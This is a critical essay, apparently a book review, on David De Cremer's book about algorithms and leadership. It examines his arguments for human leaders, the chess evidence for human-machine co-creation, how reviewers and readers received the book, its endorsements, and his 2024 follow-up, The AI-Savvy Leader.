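Even if employees strongly prefer one kind of leader, that doesn't settle who should lead, because people can be content with a bad arrangement. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people do production tasks in the video game Minecraft under human, AI or mixed management. Those with an AI manager tolerated lower pay and stayed just as motivated. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (2026) suggest that people may accept bad news more readily from an AI because they are less alert to its biases than to a person's. An employer could exploit that. De Cremer's case for human leadership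 is safer if it rests on responsibility rather than on what employees will accept.

### Leading without understanding

The arguments from creativity and ambiguity imply that a machine without understanding would fail as a leader. They would be wrong if such a machine steered a company through a recession, picked products that people came to love and calmed a frightened workforce. The argument from emotion would still partly hold, because an employee who wants her boss to care about her wouldn't get that from a perfect imitation of care. But many human bosses don't care about their employees either, and their companies still function.

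A machine's good record as a leader would not affect the argument about purpose and responsibility, because it would not show what the company was for or give an employee with a grievance a person to hold to account. People's preference for human leaders, however, might change after a few years under a competent machine.

De Cremer's most sweeping argument is that machines have no soul. He told Knowledge at Wharton that machines replaced the body in the Industrial Revolution and that some people expect AI to replace the mind, but that a soul connects the two. He says that in a great team one plus one makes three, and that without a soul this magic is missing. He adds that neuroscientists may understand less than 10% of how the brain works, so nobody can claim to have copied the mind. But a machine doesn't have to copy a mind to do its work, as AlphaGo showed by beating a Go champion without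 a replica of the champion's brain.

If a soul makes leaders better at their jobs, machines should keep failing at some of a leader's tasks however much engineers improve them. So far, better models and tools have reduced the failures, at least in Anthropic's shop. If a soul makes no difference to performance, lacking one doesn't show that machines can't lead. It might still matter to whether they should, because De Cremer seems to value the soul as the capacity to care what happens to people. That argument requires only that AI has no feelings, which De Cremer mostly takes for granted.

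## The book's advice to leaders and how the book was received

In the later chapters, De Cremer discusses what human leaders should do once algorithms are all around them. He thinks co-creation between people and algorithms requires leaders who are clear about purpose and good at including others. He explained both ideas in a 2021 online talk for Thinkers50, a company that ranks management thinkers.

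### Starting with the purpose

De Cremer says many executives hire data scientists, ask them what the data show and treat the answer as a strategy. He jokes that these data scientists are underpaid, because they are doing the executive's job. He wants leaders to decide first what the organisation is for, turn that into questions, and only then look for data to answer them.

A call centre could use the software that predicts resignations either to recruit replacements early or to find out which teams people most want to leave. De Cremer thinks companies mostly want such tools for efficiency, and he warns that staff who feel reduced to data will resist or start working without thinking.

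De Cremer blames what happened at Facebook on the "innovation only bias", developers' absorption in perfecting a technology. He may be too kind to the company. He also told Knowledge at Wharton that the big technology companies had adopted a business model in which the customer became the product, because customers' data were valuable to them. If that business model was the problem, a clearer purpose would not have helped, because making money from data is already a purpose, and a platform that gathers a lot of data serves it well. De Cremer says the purpose must also be good for people, but in the talk and the interviews he doesn't explain what leaders should do if their shareholders prefer a more profitable one.

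### Working with machines

De Cremer uses "inclusion" partly to mean getting departments to talk to each other, which is ordinary advice but addresses a real problem. He has worked with multinationals that set up an internal data service and found that other departments hardly used it. The data specialists didn't know the business, the departments didn't understand the specialists' language, and nobody had told either side where the data work fitted in.

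De Cremer told Knowledge at Wharton that "new diversity" in the book means the awareness of "us versus them" that he expects once AI becomes a co-worker and even a kind of citizen. In *AI Should Augment Human Intelligence, Not Replace It*, a 2021 *Harvard Business Review* article, De Cremer and former world chess champion Garry Kasparov use the phrase for teams made up of people and machines. They expect people to treat the machine as they might treat any outsider, by distrusting it, telling it less and avoiding it. They say team leaders should learn to recognise these reactions and deal with them.

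The comparison with human diversity is limited, because distrusting a new colleague for where she comes from is unfair to her, while distrusting a program wrongs nobody and may be sensible. A recruiter who stops giving her notes to a hiring program may be prejudiced against machines, or she may have noticed that it marks down anyone who took time off to raise children. Her boss needs to check the program before trying to change her attitude.

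De Cremer has his own reasons to agree. In the Thinkers50 talk, he said that complaining about a biased AI is like complaining about your reflection, since the AI learned from your data, and he suggested using the AI to find your own blind spots. He also told the Psychology of Technology Institute that a leader's first responsibility is to explain to employees why the company is using AI, what value it brings and how it will work, and an honest explanation would have to include the program's mistakes.

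The evidence for co-creation comes from chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov tried playing with a computer's help. He played the Bulgarian Veselin Topalov in León in 1998, each with a PC beside him. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. In 2005 a website held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs with three computers won it, ahead of grandmasters with powerful machines. De Cremer and Kasparov conclude that a good process for working together matters more than the strength of the player or the program.

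The León match is less encouraging than they make it sound. The PCs seem to have cancelled out the stronger player's advantage, and a company whose competitors buy the same software may likewise find its best people no longer set it apart. The 2005 result comes from a single tournament, held when people could still improve on a chess program's choices. The amateurs won by coordinating and coaching their computers, but better programs need less coaching. De Cremer himself said in 2021 that AI had become a much better chess player than people could ever be. Chess also has fixed rules and an agreed winner, so it is a closed system in his sense. A better argument for co-creation is that people in a company often know things nobody has written down, such as which customer is about to complain.

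### What leaders should learn

In a Goodreads review, Alvin Soh reports that De Cremer wants education to focus on "sense-making", which covers empathy, ethical judgement, critical thinking, curiosity, agility, imagination, creativity and emotional intelligence.

De Cremer wants leaders to be "tech savvy", which means knowing what an algorithm does, where it fails, and where in a company's decisions a person has to stay involved. He doesn't want them to become programmers. He told executives who wanted to learn to code that they were a little too old for it and that their business experience was worth more. He dislikes the word "retraining" because it suggests that everything people have done in their careers is useless.

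He backs this advice with a forecast he calls the "feeling economy". He expects salaries to depend more and more on soft skills over the 10 to 15 years from 2021. The OECD found that about a third of managers who use algorithmic tools now need more social skills, which gives his forecast some support, but the finding doesn't cover pay.

But he also says that at most 10% of the world's jobs are creative, and that financial firms spend almost their whole AI budget on automating work and very little on helping employees do it better. He gives no source for these figures. He predicts a crisis in which companies cut jobs without investing in new ones. If the figures are roughly right, an insurance clerk who takes a course in creative thinking will still need an employer with a job that uses it. The advice is therefore more useful to employers than to their staff. De Cremer does tell companies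 to pair every cost-cutting strategy with an investment strategy.

De Cremer had also polled some of the executives who doubted the value of soft skills. Of those who answered, 76% thought more automation would speed up the pace of work, and 59% thought employees would be treated more like machines. He doesn't say how many people took part, and the statements he read out all pointed in the same direction, which makes it easy to agree, so the poll mostly confirms that the people he was teaching were worried.

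### Reviewers and interviewers

The professional reviews are few, short and mostly friendly. In Master Investor, Richard Gill called the book "thought-provoking and highly topical" and recommended it mainly to people who manage businesses, though he added that it might also help investors spot companies worth buying. Gill says De Cremer believes algorithms can replace almost any leadership quality, but getAbstract more accurately presents this view as the first part of his argument. getAbstract rated the book 8 out of 10, found it logical and balanced, and labelled it "applicable". The company sells summaries of the books it rates, so a good rating also advertises its own product.

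Öykü Işık, a professor of digital strategy at the Swiss business school IMD, was less enthusiastic. In IMD's *Six books on AI written by intelligent humans* (2024), she called the book "a light take" on robots as employees, team members and bosses. She still recommended it for prompting thought about working alongside technology and about why inclusive and purpose-driven leadership is becoming more important. She pointed to another book on her list, Kavita Ganesan's *The Business Case for AI*, for practical help, and praised its tips and templates.

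The book seems to have had no reviews in academic journals or major newspapers, though scholars have cited it. Schafheitle, in *Bermuda Triangle of Leadership*, cites Chapter 6 as an authority for the view that companies need human leaders to make sense of events, look ahead, put things in context and show compassion, but doesn't examine De Cremer's argument.

Interviewers did little to challenge De Cremer. The Psychology of Technology Institute said it was thrilled to feature him and mostly asked him to explain his views. Knowledge at Wharton asked the most promising question, about the limits of management by algorithm. When De Cremer answered that there were none, the interviewer moved on to how algorithms could serve humanity. A follow-up about dismissals, or about the parts of a manager's day that no KPI records, would have been more useful to readers. During the Thinkers50 session,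 the closest thing to a challenge came from a viewer called Robert, who was concerned that De Cremer had discussed Frederick Taylor at all. De Cremer replied that he brings Taylor up only because companies still run on Taylor's ideas.

### Readers

By January 2026, 73 people had rated the book on Goodreads, with an average of about 3.5 stars. The most common rating was three stars, given by 33 people. Another 33 gave it four or five stars, and seven gave it one or two.

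Only 12 people had written reviews. The most specific criticism came in April 2024, from a reader who found the discussion simplistic and abstract, with no cases and no suggestions that current leaders could use. Another reader had expected an analysis of what AI would do to jobs and society but found a "feel good book" about leadership skills. A reviewer writing in Russian gave up about a third of the way through because the ideas seemed banal, and so probably missed De Cremer's reply to his own opening case.

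Other readers liked the book. One said it had cleared up some fears and misconceptions about AI, and another valued its discussion of trust between people and algorithms but found it repetitive at times. One credited it with practical strategies, which others said it lacked. Two of the warmest reviews appeared within ten days of publication, from accounts with no other reviews. They may be sincere, but they deserve less weight than reviews from people who rate books regularly.

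### Endorsements and promotion

Harriman House's page for the book lists four endorsements under "Reviews". One is from Melanie Richards, deputy chair of KPMG in the UK, the accounting firm that endowed De Cremer's chair at Cambridge. Another is from Alexandros Papaspyridis of Microsoft, who joined De Cremer on the panel at the book's launch, according to Harriman House's *Virtual Book Launch*. A third is from Stuart Crainer, a co-founder of Thinkers50, which put De Cremer on its list of thinkers to watch in January 2021 and later shortlisted him for an award that its page calls both the Digital Thinking Award and the Leadership Award. The fourth is from James Bradley, who wrote *Flags of Our Fathers*. The endorsements may be sincere, but publishers choose endorsements to sell books.

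The claim that Wharton named the book one of the best leadership books of 2020 is unconfirmed. A speaker biography at Imperial College London lists it among Wharton's 15 best leadership books to read that year, while Stern Strategy Group, a speakers' agency, attributes the choice to Wharton School Press, the school's publishing arm. Both texts were written to promote De Cremer as a speaker. They also report that the Kindle edition topped Amazon's charts, but neither specifies which chart or gives a sales figure.

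### Practical help and the later work

The complaint that the book gives little practical help is partly fair. De Cremer warned in Chapter 1 that it was not a technical manual, and a book about who should lead doesn't have to explain how to choose software. But he wrote it for managers, and telling them to be curious, humble and clear about their purpose doesn't help them much in deciding what to automate.

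De Cremer's 2021 articles only partly filled the gap. *Synergy or conflict?* (Stollberger and De Cremer, 2021) offered managers guidance on using AI in creative work without neglecting the needs of the people involved. De Cremer and Kasparov ended with recommendations that were still general, advising leaders to prepare for distrust of machines, become skilled at bringing people and machines together, and keep a human in charge of how the team works.

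*The AI-Savvy Leader* (2024), from Harvard Business Review Press, is a more direct response to some readers' wish for practical help in 2020, and it sets out nine actions for leaders. Publishers Weekly called it a "substantial business manual" that managed to give meaningful guidance while staying broad. In one exercise, leaders rank their repetitive and manual tasks by effort or cost, then look for AI that can do the tasks at the top of the list. If a call centre's staff spend 30 hours a week typing up notes and three hours arranging shifts, the notes rank first, and a manager could start looking for software right away.

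The exercise doesn't determine how the 30 hours are used. De Cremer wants employees to spend such time on the more creative parts of their jobs, but the call centre could just as easily employ one person fewer. Part of his argument against this is the case of a company that used AI to monitor its workers' progress and ended up with more mistakes and resignations. He thinks the workers felt they were being treated like robots. He doesn't name the company, so readers can't check whether something else was wrong there.

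Much of the advice is the same as in 2020. According to Knowledge at Wharton's report on a webinar about the new book, De Cremer still wants leaders to connect AI to the organisation's purpose, explain it to employees and bring technical and business experts together. His slogan is now "humans-first, AI second". This was another gentle interview, as the host, Stefano Puntoni, is an old friend and agreed with him.

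One Goodreads reader suspected that the 2020 book superficially adapted existing material on purpose-driven and inclusive leadership to AI. De Cremer would probably partly agree. In the webinar he said his biggest insight was that leadership behaviour that worked in the past would also work today, though in a different relationship. In a passage from the new book, reprinted as *Is AI a no-brainer?* (2024), he calls classic business leadership a prerequisite for using AI well. If he is right, leaders need the old advice, but those who already know it have less reason to buy a book about algorithms.

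De Cremer's advice has changed less than the problem it addresses. In 2020 he was reassuring executives who feared that machines would take over their decisions. By 2024 he was writing for leaders who did not understand generative AI, which produces text and images, but were under pressure to adopt it.

He has also become more cautious about AI replacing people. In 2020 he predicted that many or even most managerial jobs would be automated in the short term. In his 2021 Thinkers50 talk he said this would happen if companies kept managing as they did, and he estimated that data and administration took up 55% to 60% of a manager's work. Even if software took over all of that, a manager would still have about two days of work a week. By 2024 he was urging companies to use AI to support their employees rather than replace them.
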